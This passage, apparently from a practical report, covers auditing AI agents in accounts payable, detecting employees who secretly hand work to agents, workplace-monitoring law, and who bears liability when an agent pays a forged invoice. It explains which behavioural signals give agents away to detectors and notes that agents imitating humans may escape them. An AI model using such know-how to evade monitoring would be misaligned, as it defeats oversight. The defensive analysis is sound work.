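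Employers often hold such records already. Illingworth (2026), in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, reports that Microsoft's compliance software audits every interaction with its Copilot assistant. It copies employees' prompts and the answers into a hidden folder in their mailboxes, where compliance staff can search them. Illingworth knows of no case in which an employer disciplined someone for what they had typed into such a tool. The nearest example involves workplace chat at a British contact centre, where the telecoms company BT read three months of messages after one report of misuse and dismissed two employees. Both won claims for unfair dismissal, with awards of £26,396 and £31,553.

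Once the records exist, a search can grow beyond its original purpose. Someone investigating the payment of invoice 20817 needs the records for that invoice but not Maya's other requests that week, which might include a question to an office assistant about sick pay. The company should therefore search by trace identifier first and require a second person's approval for any search by employee name.

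Flanagan sees a risk that outside services could use stable identifiers to link one person's activities. Trace identifiers that leave the company add to that risk. Even without Maya's name, the audit context can reveal how many agents took part in a job and how they were connected. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that operators of existing tracing systems routinely use such data to profile accounts, and that attackers use it for reconnaissance.

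They offer several design replies.

- **Pseudonyms.** The agent can use a different identifier for Maya at each service, so that two services can't match their records. At the company's boundary, a gateway can replace the delegation chain with a meaningless code, and only the company's own store can translate it back.
- **Split custody.** The transparency log can hold only a hash of a record while the company keeps the text. Where a service doesn't need an identifier itself, the company can encrypt it so that only a chosen auditor can read it.
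- **Limited retention.** The draft leaves the periods for redaction and deletion to later guidance.

A hash of a short record hides very little. If somebody registers the hash of an amount up to €5,000, a laptop can try all 500,000 possible values, one for each cent, in about a second. The company should add a long random number to each record before hashing it and keep that number private. Even then, as Kühlewind and Birkholz point out, the registration reveals that something happened at a particular time.

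Hashes also let the company delete text without breaking the chain. If each entry contains the hash of Maya's request instead of the request itself, the company can later erase the text and its random number. The remaining entries still pass verification, and nobody can recover what she wrote.

Retention periods can then differ by record type. The company might keep delegation, authorisation and service records for as long as it keeps the invoice, because they are part of the evidence for a payment. It could delete the wording of routine requests after six months unless the payment is under investigation. Someone who discovers a fraud in the seventh month will then know what authority the agent had but may not know what Maya asked it to do. That loss is reasonable for invoices, because the request is nearly the same every time. If an agent negotiates contracts, the wording may be the most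 important evidence, and the company should keep it longer.

### Rebuilding one payment

An auditor can test the records by choosing one past payment and trying to reconstruct it without asking Maya, her manager or the agent what happened. The auditor should pick the payment from the bank statement, because the company's own audit store would not include a payment that the agent never logged.

1. Find the service record that matches the amount, date and receiving account on the bank statement.
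2. Follow the parent links back to a person's request or to a scheduled instruction. Note each agent on the way.
3. Replay the authorisation records and work out what the agent was allowed to do at the moment it prepared the payment.
4. Identify the running copy and find its last attestation result before that moment.
5. Recalculate the hashes and compare the result with a hash that the company sent outside at the time. Check the signatures and any receipts.
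6. Write down the account of events, and only then show it to Maya and the finance team.

A failure at any step shows what needs repair. If the trail stops at the PDF reader, that tool isn't passing on the trace identifier. If the auditor can't establish the agent's permissions at 10:42, the authorisation server is recording new tokens but not changes or expiry. If Maya remembers approving a payment that has no approval record, the approval system and the audit store aren't connected.

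One successful test is weak evidence about the other payments, so the auditor should repeat it on a random sample. If 5% of payments had a gap in their records, a sample of 60 would miss the problem only about 5% of the time, since 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046. The sample should include some payments from outside working hours, when agents run on scheduled instructions and no clerk is there to notice a missing request. The auditor should also check a few requests that the finance system refused, because they won't appear on any bank statement and are often the first sign that someone is trying to misuse an agent.

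## Telling whether an employee has secretly handed work to an agent

An audit trail is reliable only if it correctly identifies who did the work. Suppose Tom, who works in accounts payable, sets up his own agent, gives it his password and lets it process his invoices while he does something else. The finance system records `user=tom` on every line, so an auditor who reconstructs one of those payments will find a complete trail that names Tom instead of the agent.

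In covert delegation, an employee has an agent do work that the employer believes the employee is doing. Certificates and delegation tokens don't expose it, because they identify only agents that sign in as agents.

### Four kinds of use and the harm each does

Many employees use AI without mentioning it, most of them in much milder ways than Tom. An employer needs to distinguish at least four cases.

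| Case | Example | Main harm |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted and disclosed | Tom uses the company's invoice agent, and the log names it | Quality: Tom may miss the agent's mistakes |
| Permitted but undisclosed | Tom has the approved assistant write a report and hands it in as his own | Trust and quality: his manager misjudges his skill and doesn't know what to check |
| Forbidden tool | Tom pastes a supplier's price list into a free chatbot | Confidentiality: an outside company now has the prices |
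| Whole job under the employee's login | An agent signs in as Tom every morning and does his invoices | Security: an unregistered agent has his password and all his access |

The cases can overlap. An agent that does Tom's whole job probably also sends company data to an outside model provider, and because Tom shared his password, the company can no longer use his login to prove that he took an action himself.

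Covert delegation can also defeat controls that rely on two people. Many companies require one employee to prepare a payment and another to release it. If both employees have secretly handed their step to an agent, the log shows two people, but neither has looked at the invoice.

An agent could make fewer mistakes than the employee who secretly handed it the work, but the employer would still have lost control of a password and be paying for judgement that the employee no longer exercises.

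### How common it is

The largest survey on the subject, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), covered 32,352 working people in 47 countries. It asked employees who used AI how often they had done certain things at work, including "avoided revealing when you've used AI tools in your work" and "presented AI-generated content as your own". On one of these items, 61% said they had done so at least rarely, and on the other, 55% did. The shares who answered "sometimes" or more often were 42% and 39%. The report's combined figure for "non-transparent use" is 57%.

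Summaries of the survey have reported these numbers imprecisely. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* joins the two items with "and", which implies that more than half of employees had done both. HCAMag's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work* compares 51% of Australians with 57% globally, but the Australian figure covers only people who presented AI work as their own, while the global figure combines both items. Melbourne Business School's account of the Australian results says that 60% had hidden their use of AI.

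The 57% also excludes the 27% of employees who never intentionally used AI at work, so it corresponds to about 42% of all employees. The questions were broad enough to include someone who once let a chatbot polish an email. But University of Melbourne and KPMG researchers think people may have under-reported such behaviour even in an anonymous survey. The answers date from 2024, before agents like Tom's were common in offices.

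Commercial polls are weaker evidence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit*, reported a poll of 2,037 working US adults conducted for WalkMe, which sells software to help staff use workplace applications. The share who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. Lichtenberg doesn't explain how the pollster recruited respondents, so the fall could partly reflect a different mix of people. Workers could also have stopped thinking of AI use as passing off work as their own.

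Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) has the best sample. The research group surveyed 1,106 employed US adults in July through a panel that recruits from randomly selected addresses, which reduces self-selection bias. Of those surveyed, 20% worked in a job where AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team had previously given to a colleague or contractor. Epoch AI did not ask whether anyone had concealed this delegation.

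None of these surveys measures covert delegation of a whole job, but the Epoch AI results suggest a rough ceiling. AI did most or all of the work for 10% of the people who design software, and for less than 7% of those doing each of the other nine tasks. Someone who had handed over an entire job would have AI doing most or all of the work on every task in it, so the share who have done this is probably well below 10%. This estimate assumes that people who hide their AI use from their employers report it accurately in surveys.

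### Why people keep quiet

Some employees hide their use of AI because they fear what their colleagues will think. For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 office workers in fields such as law, accounting and marketing. A trainee solicitor avoided the subject because older colleagues looked down on AI. A cybersecurity engineer didn't want to admit using it while the company's policies were still drafts, and believed that everyone else was keeping quiet for the same reason.

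Shame was one motive, but several of the people Xia and colleagues interviewed took pride in removing the signs of AI from their work, because spotting and correcting the AI's weaknesses proved their own expertise. One lecturer kept words such as "delves" out of his own writing by following his university's guidelines for catching students who use AI. An employee like this may have checked the work very carefully and still not disclose that it began with AI.

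Freelancers who use AI often think there is nothing to disclose. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, interviewed 41 freelancers and then surveyed freelancers and clients. Sixteen of the interviewees disclosed AI use only if a client asked, five disclosed it from the start, and three would not disclose it at all. Most who stayed silent did so because they saw AI as being as ordinary as a word processor, and few because they feared the client's reaction.

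In the surveys, 25.9% of clients expected freelancers to say without being asked that they had used AI, but only 8.6% of freelancers said they would. Nearly two thirds of freelancers thought clients could usually recognise AI work, while clients rated their own ability to do so at 3.11 out of 5, barely above the midpoint.

Written rules were of limited help. When Hwang and colleagues showed clients' policies to another 100 freelancers, they overestimated what strict policies allowed and underestimated what generous ones allowed. Some policies headed "no AI" still permitted it for drafting. Many allowed AI for "minor" tasks, and freelancers thought this covered writing emails, while clients considered an email to a customer a major task. When a client banned AI outright, freelancers who had used it often preferred not to disclose it, because doing so would only confirm that they had broken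 the rule.

A freelancer's client mostly buys a result, while an employer also controls how the work is done and which systems it touches. But bans seem to cause similar problems in offices. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 67% of AI users whose employers banned generative AI reported behaviour such as uploading company information to public tools, compared with 33% of those whose employers had no policy. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because employees can't break a policy that doesn't exist. Employers with sensitive data may also be more likely to impose a ban.

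A ban is much harder on some people than on others. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) examined how blind and low-vision software professionals use AI. Some of the eight participants whose employers prohibited it admitted using it secretly. One described the difficulty of pressing a series of keys to find a chat message while everyone in a meeting waited. Another, who sometimes had colleagues reporting to them, had "turned a blind eye" to secret use when it seemed responsible and seemed to improve the work.

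Tom has another reason to keep quiet, and a clearer policy will not remove it. If he tells his manager that an agent can do his job, the company may decide it doesn't need him. WalkMe's chief executive, Dan Adika, told Lichtenberg that a team of ten could shrink to three once an AI system had learned what its members knew.

### What typing and mouse movements reveal

An employer that can't rely on disclosure may try to recognise an agent by how it operates a web page. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website that recorded every key press, scroll and mouse movement, along with browser details such as fonts and screen size. Seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, each completed 1,000 sessions, divided among booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers, producing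 546 sessions.

The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions and used it to sort the rest into eight groups, one for each of the seven agents and one for people. They also trained it on two of the three tasks and tested it on the third. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Evidence | Familiar tasks | Hardest unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|
| Browser details | 0.82 | Not tested |
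| Behaviour | 0.9994 | 0.63 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Mouse movement was one of the clearest signals. A person moves the pointer across the screen in a continuous curve, whereas all seven agents made it jump straight to where they were about to click. Three of the agents pasted whole passages of text, and Claude usually filled in a field without pressing any keys. The agents that did type left an average of one to ten milliseconds between keys, with little variation. People typed much more slowly and less regularly, and they often pressed one key before releasing the last. Most agents also scrolled in sudden jumps.

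The classifier needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance when it combined behaviour and browser details. Cloudflare's free bot protection for websites fully blocked only one of the seven agents on the same site. That agent was Manus, which is on Cloudflare's list of bots that identify themselves.

In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (July 2026), Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues asked how little information a detector needs. They recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a browser through Playwright, a common automation tool, and compared them with recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out) and with simulated conventional bots. They trained 9,401 detectors on different combinations of up to five measurements, and separately removed measurements one by one from a full set of 17.

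In the test data, two measurements were enough to catch every agent without a false alarm: the number of mouse movements recorded per second and how much the length of a click varied. Playwright produces hardly any mouse movements, and its clicks all last almost the same time. A single measurement was not enough. One such detector caught every agent, but only by classifying everybody as an agent, so two thirds of its alarms were false.

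The detector picked up a signal from the automation tool, so it would probably also flag an ordinary script that fills in forms through Playwright with no AI involved. Choudhary and colleagues had expected to recognise agents by their rhythm, with a pause while the model generates its next steps followed by a burst of actions, but the detector did not need any of the measurements designed to capture this.

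An employer should also be careful about buying a standard bot detector for this purpose. When the researchers trained four detectors only to separate people from conventional bots, one caught every agent, but the other three each classified 30% to 39.1% of agent sessions as human. Adding a separate category for agents removed these errors.

These detection methods may not keep working. Choudhary and colleagues still caught agents that imitated human mouse movements, but they expect agents that control a computer by other means to escape detection. Wang and colleagues expect the differences between agents and people to shrink as agents behave more like people.

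### From a test website to an office

Detecting agents was much easier in these studies than it would be in Tom's office. The students used their own computers and the agents mostly ran on the researchers' machines or in the cloud, so browser details helped to separate people from agents. Tom's agent may run in his own browser, with the same fonts and screen. The company would then have to rely on behaviour alone, and detectors that did so performed much worse on unfamiliar tasks. Some of those errors may have come from mistaking one agent for another, which wouldn't matter to an employer who only wants to know whether Tom is at the keyboard.

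Every session in both studies was also either entirely human or entirely automated. At work, Tom might read an invoice, let the agent fill in the form, correct one field himself and press the button. Many people would probably use an agent this way, but a detector trained only on the two kinds of session in the studies has no category for a mixture of them.

The company can put a recording script on the pages of its own finance system, but it can't easily add one to every desktop program or outside website its staff use. An agent that reads Tom's mail through a programming interface, with his access token, produces no typing or mouse movements. If an agent writes a report on Tom's home computer and he retypes it into the company's system, the detector will correctly classify the typing as human.

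Detectors can also mistake people who work in unusual ways for agents. Many blind employees use only the keyboard, and the two-measurement detector treats a lack of mouse movement as a sign of automation. Employees who dictate, paste from templates or fill in forms with a password manager may also look like agents. Wang and colleagues tested only undergraduates, and the human recordings in the July study contained no typing, so an employer can't use either study to estimate how often it would wrongly accuse these people.

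### What a daily test would do to 1,000 staff

Even a good detector produces many false accusations when few people are guilty. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 50 secretly delegate their work. It runs a test every day that detects 95% of the delegators and wrongly flags 2% of the honest staff. On the first day it flags

50 × 0.95 = 47.5 delegators

950 × 0.02 = 19 honest employees

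In general, if a share *p* of staff are delegators, the detection rate is *d* and the false alarm rate is *f*, the share of flagged people who really are delegators is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Here that is 71%, so more than a quarter of the people flagged have done nothing wrong.

Each additional test increases the number of honest employees who are flagged at least once. If errors are independent, an honest employee with a 98% chance of passing each day has a 0.98²⁰ ≈ 66.8% chance of passing on all 20 working days in a month. The other 33.2% of honest staff, about 316 people, would be flagged at least once. The company could act only when someone is flagged on at least five days, but whether this works depends on what causes the errors.

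| Rule over 20 days | Delegators flagged | Honest staff flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least once, independent errors | 50 | 316 |
| At least five times, independent errors | 50 | 0 |
| At least five times, same people misread every day | 48 | 19 |

Requiring repeated flags protects honest employees who had one odd day, but not those whose way of working always looks odd to the detector. If errors were independent, they would almost never hit the same honest person five times. But if the detector wrongly flags a blind employee for working from the keyboard, it will do so again the next day, and twenty flags in a month would look like overwhelming evidence to a manager.

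The assumed 2% false-alarm rate may even be too low. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the classifier that combined behaviour and browser details made no mistakes, but the test data included only about 109 human sessions. Having no false alarms in that many sessions is still consistent with a true rate as high as 2.7%.

A flag is therefore a reason to look for other evidence, and the company can start with less intrusive evidence. It can check whether its scan of company computers found agent software, or whether Tom's account was active while he was in a meeting. Before anyone suggests misconduct, it should also ask whether he uses assistive technology or an approved script.

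### What employers may monitor

Employers have legitimate reasons to check whether employees are secretly using agents. A company has to protect its suppliers' data, show its auditors that two people handled a payment, and find out whose password an intruder is using. In some professions the law requires a qualified person to exercise judgement, and an employee who secretly handed that judgement to an agent would put the employer in breach.

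Workers object that monitoring keystrokes reveals far more than whether an agent is present, including how fast Maya types, when she takes breaks and perhaps when she is tired or ill. To find 50 people who secretly use agents, the employer also monitors 950 who don't, and a manager can easily start using the data to rank staff. Such monitoring may already be spreading. In the survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 42% of employees at organisations that use AI said AI had increased the monitoring of staff.

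European law gives these objections considerable weight. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer must show that monitoring is necessary and proportionate, and assess the risks beforehand if they are likely to be high. Typing patterns can become specially protected biometric data if the employer uses them to confirm that the person typing is Tom. The GDPR also restricts the use of software alone to make decisions with serious effects, so a company could not safely dismiss Tom only because a detector flagged him.

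The EU AI Act generally classes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour as high-risk. Once the Act's duties for these systems apply, employers will have to inform staff and their representatives before using one. US federal law leaves employers much more freedom to monitor their own systems, but New York requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring.

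European authorities have considered both how employers monitor employees and whether they warn them. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romanian courts had failed to protect an engineer whose employer monitored his private messages and dismissed him. Those courts had not properly examined whether the employer had warned him about the extent of the monitoring, or whether a less intrusive method would have been enough. In December 2024, France's data protection authority fined a property company €40,000 for excessive monitoring. The company's software took screenshots and counted periods without keyboard or mouse activity as time not worked, although employees might have been in a meeting or on the phone.

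Keystroke evidence can also support a dismissal. In *Cheikho v Insurance Australia Group Services* (2023), Australia's Fair Work Commission upheld the dismissal of a home worker whose computer records showed long periods without a keystroke during working hours. The employer had already warned her about her performance.

None of these cases involved an AI agent, and the Australian one depended on whether the employee was working at all. Tom's invoices do get done, so a low keystroke count is weak evidence against him. His employer's case would be stronger if it relied on the shared password, the data sent to an outside provider, or a false statement about who did the work. Each is easier to establish if a written rule already covers agents.

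### Requiring a person at sensitive steps

The company may not need to know who typed every invoice if it can be sure that a person makes the most important decisions. Web Authentication, a standard supported by the main browsers, can provide evidence of this when someone using Tom's account tries to release a payment or change a supplier's bank details.

1. The finance system sends a new random number to Tom's security key, a small device registered to him.
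2. The device asks for his fingerprint.
3. If the fingerprint matches, the device signs the number with a private key that never leaves it, and states that it has verified the user.
4. The finance system checks the signature and that statement before it accepts the change.

An agent that has only Tom's password can't complete step 2. The company has to require an approved type of physical device, because some software can also store such keys. It should also require a fingerprint rather than a PIN, because Tom could tell the agent his PIN.

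Older tokens that only prove possession are even weaker. In 2013, investigators at the telecoms company Verizon described a US software developer who had secretly outsourced his job to a contractor in China and mailed the contractor his login token. The developer had excellent performance reviews, and the company noticed only because his account was connected from China while he was at his desk.

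A fingerprint shows that Tom was present for a second or two. It doesn't show that he did the work beforehand or read what he was approving. If the system prompts him sixty times a day, he will touch the device without looking, so this check belongs at a few steps where a mistake would be serious. It also reveals much less about him than a recording of his keystrokes, since the finance system records only that he was there at 10:42.

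### Asking the employee to explain the work

A manager can also test whether Tom understands the work sent out under his name, for example by picking a payment from the past week that had a missing order number and asking how he resolved it. If Tom can explain the decision and point to the evidence, he has at least reviewed the work. If he can't, the company has a quality problem, whether or not he used an agent.

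Questioning employees about their work is effective for contracts, software and analysis, where they can be asked to explain their choices. It works badly for routine invoices, because someone who processed sixty is unlikely to remember a particular one days later. An honest but nervous employee may also do worse than a confident one who has just read the agent's summary. The manager should therefore ask soon after the work is done, allow notes, and treat a poor answer as a reason for a second conversation.

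Choosing people at random avoids turning each conversation into an accusation. Holding one 15-minute conversation a month with each of 1,000 employees takes 250 hours of their time and 250 hours of managers' time. That is roughly the work of three full-time employees, so a company would probably reserve these conversations for roles where poor judgement does the most damage.

### Giving the agent its own account

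The company can also give employees a way to declare an agent. Tom describes what his agent does, and finance IT checks it or offers an approved one. The agent then receives its own account, a register entry and a token that names Tom as the agent's principal. Tom changes his password, and from then on the log records his work and the agent's separately.

In experiments by Hwang and colleagues, freelancers were more willing to disclose AI use under policies that encouraged it. The researchers recommend replacing general bans with concrete examples of permitted work, forbidden work and what a disclosure should contain. For accounts payable, a rule might allow an approved agent to match invoices and prepare payments, forbid any agent from using a person's password, and require the employee to name the agent in the payment record.

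The company also has to provide tools that people want to use. Among employees who used AI in the survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. If the declared route takes three months to approve an agent, employees will use a free one that they can start using the same day.

Tom still has little reason to come forward if he expects to lose his job. The company could promise not to discipline people who declare an agent by a certain date, provided they have caused no serious harm, and not to cut their jobs for a year because of what they reveal. Such a promise costs money but may be cheaper than months of monitoring. It also ends the password sharing at once, whereas detection only starts an investigation.

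| Response | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring keystrokes and mouse movements | Software probably operated the page | False accusations, intrusion and agents that never touch the page |
| Proof of human presence | The employee was there at one step | The employee may approve without reading |
| Explaining the work | The employee understands the result | Slow, and poor for routine tasks |
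| Declared agent with its own account | Which work the agent did | People who fear for their jobs may not declare it |

Most companies should start by giving employees a way to declare the agents they use, and should require proof of human presence for payments and other sensitive changes. Once approved agents have their own accounts, automation under a person's login has few innocent explanations, so a confirmed case is easier to judge. Keystroke monitoring is hard to justify for a whole workforce, but a company might use it for a limited time on a system where it already has evidence of misuse.

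As more delegators switch to the declared route, a larger share of a detector's flags will be wrong. Suppose 40 of the 50 delegators move their agents to proper accounts. The same daily test would then flag about 10 remaining delegators and 20 honest employees, so two out of three flags would be wrong.

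## Deciding who is responsible when an agent causes harm

Even when a company knows that an agent did a piece of work, it still has to decide who is responsible if the work goes wrong. "Responsible" can mean the party that caused the harm, the one that has to explain what happened and put it right, the one that pays, or the one that may deserve discipline. These can all be different parties.

If a delivery driver skids on worn tyres into a parked car, the driver caused the damage, the depot manager has to explain the tyres, and an insurer pays for the repair. If the manager had ordered new tyres the day before, perhaps nobody deserves discipline. An agent can be one of the causes of a harm, but it can't take any of the other roles, since it owns nothing and disciplining it would have no effect.

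### A forged invoice for €4,800

In November, Maya's agent receives invoice 20931 for €4,800. A thief has copied a regular supplier's layout and quoted a real order, but the bank account ends in 7719 instead of the supplier's 3021. The agent prepares the payment, and a colleague of Maya's releases it with the rest of the day's batch. Two weeks later the supplier asks why its bill hasn't been paid, and by then the thief has emptied the account.

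In this version, the company gave the agent its own identity and kept linked records, but it did not set up the finance system to compare an invoice's bank account with the one on file. An investigator can review the records in this order.

1. **Was it the registered agent?** The certificate belongs to `finance/invoice-agent`, copy 17, and that morning's attestation result matches the approved release. The investigator can stop looking for an impostor or an edited prompt, and the company can't disown the payment as a stranger's work.
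2. **Did the grant cover the payment?** The token allowed copy 17 to prepare a payment of up to €4,800 for this invoice on Maya's behalf. It had no condition on who received the money, so the agent stayed within its authority.
3. **Who set the limit?** Finance IT entered the €5,000 ceiling, and the head of accounts payable, who owns the agent, signed it off. Neither asked for a check on bank accounts.
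4. **Who approved?** Maya approved a plan for sixty invoices at 9:05, and her colleague released the batch at 16:30. Both screens listed suppliers and amounts but no account numbers, so neither woman could have noticed the change.
5. **What had the agent read?** The archived PDF contains the account ending in 7719 and no hidden instruction. The PDF reader copied the number correctly. The supplier database has no record of a lookup, so the agent probably never compared the two accounts.
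6. **What did the vendor promise?** The product specification in the contract lists "flags changed bank details" among the agent's functions. Finance IT took this on trust and never tested it.

The thief caused the loss on purpose, but it could happen only because the agent skipped a promised check and the finance system had no check of its own. Within the company, the head of accounts payable is accountable for the payment because he or she accepted the limit despite having the power to demand a better one. Maya followed the procedure she was given and deserves no discipline.

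The company bears the loss first, because paying a thief doesn't normally settle a debt to the real supplier. It still owes €4,800 for the goods, whoever was at fault. Its bank did what the company told it to. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number and warn of a mismatch, but business customers can opt out for payments they send in bulk, and this company had done so. The company can claim against the vendor for the function that failed, but the vendor will reply that the company should have tested it and had its own check. If they agree to split the loss equally, each loses €2,400.

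### Changing one fact

The outcome depends on details that the records may not preserve. The table changes one fact at a time, but the last row also uses a larger invoice, for a reason explained below.

| Version | Who answers inside the company | Who ends up paying | Who may face discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| As told above | Head of accounts payable | Company and vendor | Nobody |
| Maya shared her password with the agent | Head of accounts payable; Maya for the password | Probably the company alone | Maya, for the password but not the fraud |
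| Maya concealed the agent | Maya, and any manager who knew | Company, perhaps Maya in part | Maya |
| The company set no limit, and the invoice is for €48,000 | Whoever approved the agent | Company, with a smaller share for the vendor | Possibly whoever approved the agent |

If Maya shared her password, the finance system recorded only her name, so the investigator can't answer the first two questions from its records. The company then struggles to prove that the vendor's software prepared the payment. Maya broke a rule, but the forged invoice would also have worked on an agent with its own account, so her breach didn't cause the loss. If her manager wanted the agent running by Monday and the finance system offered no other way to connect it, the manager is partly to blame for the shared password.

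Slocum (2026), in *The accountability gap in autonomous AI*, argues that when agents reuse people's tokens, liability shifts to individuals who never approved the action. IBM published the article and sells products that address the problem, but Maya's case supports the point. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, told NIST that organisations need to separate what a person intended from what the agent did when they assign responsibility after a failure.

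If Maya concealed the agent, she made a decision that belonged to the company. The register lists no owner for the agent, and the company has no contract with the vendor. The only terms are the consumer terms Maya accepted when she installed the free tool. Whether she has to repay anything depends on the country. German courts don't make an employee pay for slight negligence, divide the loss for ordinary negligence, and usually make the employee pay for gross negligence. California law generally makes the employer bear losses employees incur in doing their jobs. Maya's position improves if the company gave her no way to declare an agent, or if her manager knew and said nothing.

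A €5,000 limit would not stop a payment of €4,800, so the lack of one matters only if the thief asks for more, such as €48,000. More generally, a missing control is a cause of a loss only if having it would have prevented the loss, though its absence may show that nobody thought about the risk.

### What the law settles

Courts have not treated AI agents as parties that can owe money, so a claimant has to sue a person or a company. Several rules help determine which one, and they apply in different jurisdictions.

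In most legal systems, employers must compensate outsiders for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work. Forbidding the conduct doesn't necessarily protect the employer. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), an English court held a bus company liable for a crash that its driver caused by obstructing a rival, which the company had forbidden. But in 2020 the UK Supreme Court found the supermarket chain Morrisons not liable for an employee who published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues out of a grudge. If Maya secretly used an agent to do her invoices, her case would be closer to the bus driver's, since she would be doing the company's work in a forbidden way.

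These rules apply directly to Maya's own carelessness but only by analogy to the agent, because it isn't an employee. A claimant may not need the analogy, because the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On that view, the company acted through the agent as it would through any other tool.

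In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline tried to avoid this conclusion by arguing that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal understood Air Canada to be claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It rejected that claim because the company was responsible for everything on its website, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning would still help a supplier who relied on a false order confirmation from Maya's agent.

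California has put a similar idea into law. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, added by Assembly Bill 316 and in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If Maya's company sued the vendor there, the vendor couldn't argue that the agent had skipped the comparison by itself, but it could argue that the company never tested the function.

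The statute removes one excuse but creates no new liability and doesn't divide the loss between a developer and a user. The claimant still needs a ground for the claim, such as the duty of ordinary care, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed under existing law when it analysed the bill. The law firm Baker Botts slightly overstates the statute's effect when it describes accountability as shifting to those who built, modified or deployed the AI.

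The revised EU Product Liability Directive goes further by making producers of defective software liable without proof of fault, but it would not help Maya's company. The directive (Council of the EU, 2024) limits compensation to natural persons and excludes pure economic loss, which is money lost without any injury or damage to property. It also excludes the destruction of data used for work, even if the person also uses that data privately. Maya might have a claim against an agent's producer if the agent deleted family photos from her laptop, but not if it deleted her work spreadsheets.

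Where the directive does apply, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, and a warning label isn't enough to make a defective product safe. A company can also become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service. Connecting an agent to machinery its developer did not anticipate might count as such a modification.

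Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced a vote in the German parliament for 8 October, and the governing coalition's press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirmed that the law had passed. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament on 4 December. Because a directive binds states, a private claimant generally can't enforce it directly against a company, so Austrians have to rely on the older law until parliament acts. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI. National law and contracts therefore still govern business losses like the €4,800.

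The US case *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerned whether a user's permission lets an agent into another company's system. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and on 9 March 2026 a district judge barred the assistant from the site. According to Jones Day (2026), she found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered Amazon's systems without authorisation after Amazon told it to stop.

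On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how the assistant worked. The assistant sends screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity, which returns instructions for that computer to carry out. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon, because the assistant "is a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

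The court decided that Perplexity was probably not the one accessing Amazon's site. It did not decide that a customer's permission overrides Amazon's refusal. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service against its customers, and the court left open other claims against Perplexity. The result might also differ for an agent that connects to a website directly from its developer's servers. Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case on 18 August, as FindLaw reported, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). If Maya's agent signs in to a supplier's portal that forbids agents, her company may therefore be the one to face a claim.

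| Rule | Where it binds | Bearing on the €4,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's liability | Most countries, in different forms | None for the company's own loss; direct if Maya's carelessness harms an outsider |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | The two parties | Analogy only |
| California's AB 316 | Civil claims under California law | Direct, if the company sues the vendor there |
| Product Liability Directive | EU member states, through national laws | None, because a business lost money |
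| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Federal courts in nine western US states, for the anti-hacking law | Analogy only |

### What contracts and insurance leave uncovered

Vendors of business software commonly limit their liability to the fees paid in the past twelve months, exclude indirect losses and require the customer to review the output. If a company pays €800 a month for its agent, the cap would be €9,600. If a flaw in the agent let a thief take €300,000, the cap would cover about 3% of the loss. National law can override some of these terms. German courts, for example, don't let a vendor use standard terms to exclude liability for gross negligence, even when the customer is another business.

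The vendor probably rents its model from another company under terms that also cap liability, so it may be unable to recover what it pays to Maya's company. This gives it a reason to promise as little as possible. A buyer should make sure the contract commits the vendor to providing the functions the buyer relies on, such as the check on bank details, because the vendor may dismiss a sentence on its website as advertising. The buyer also needs a right to see the vendor's logs, because it may be unable to prove that a function failed without them.

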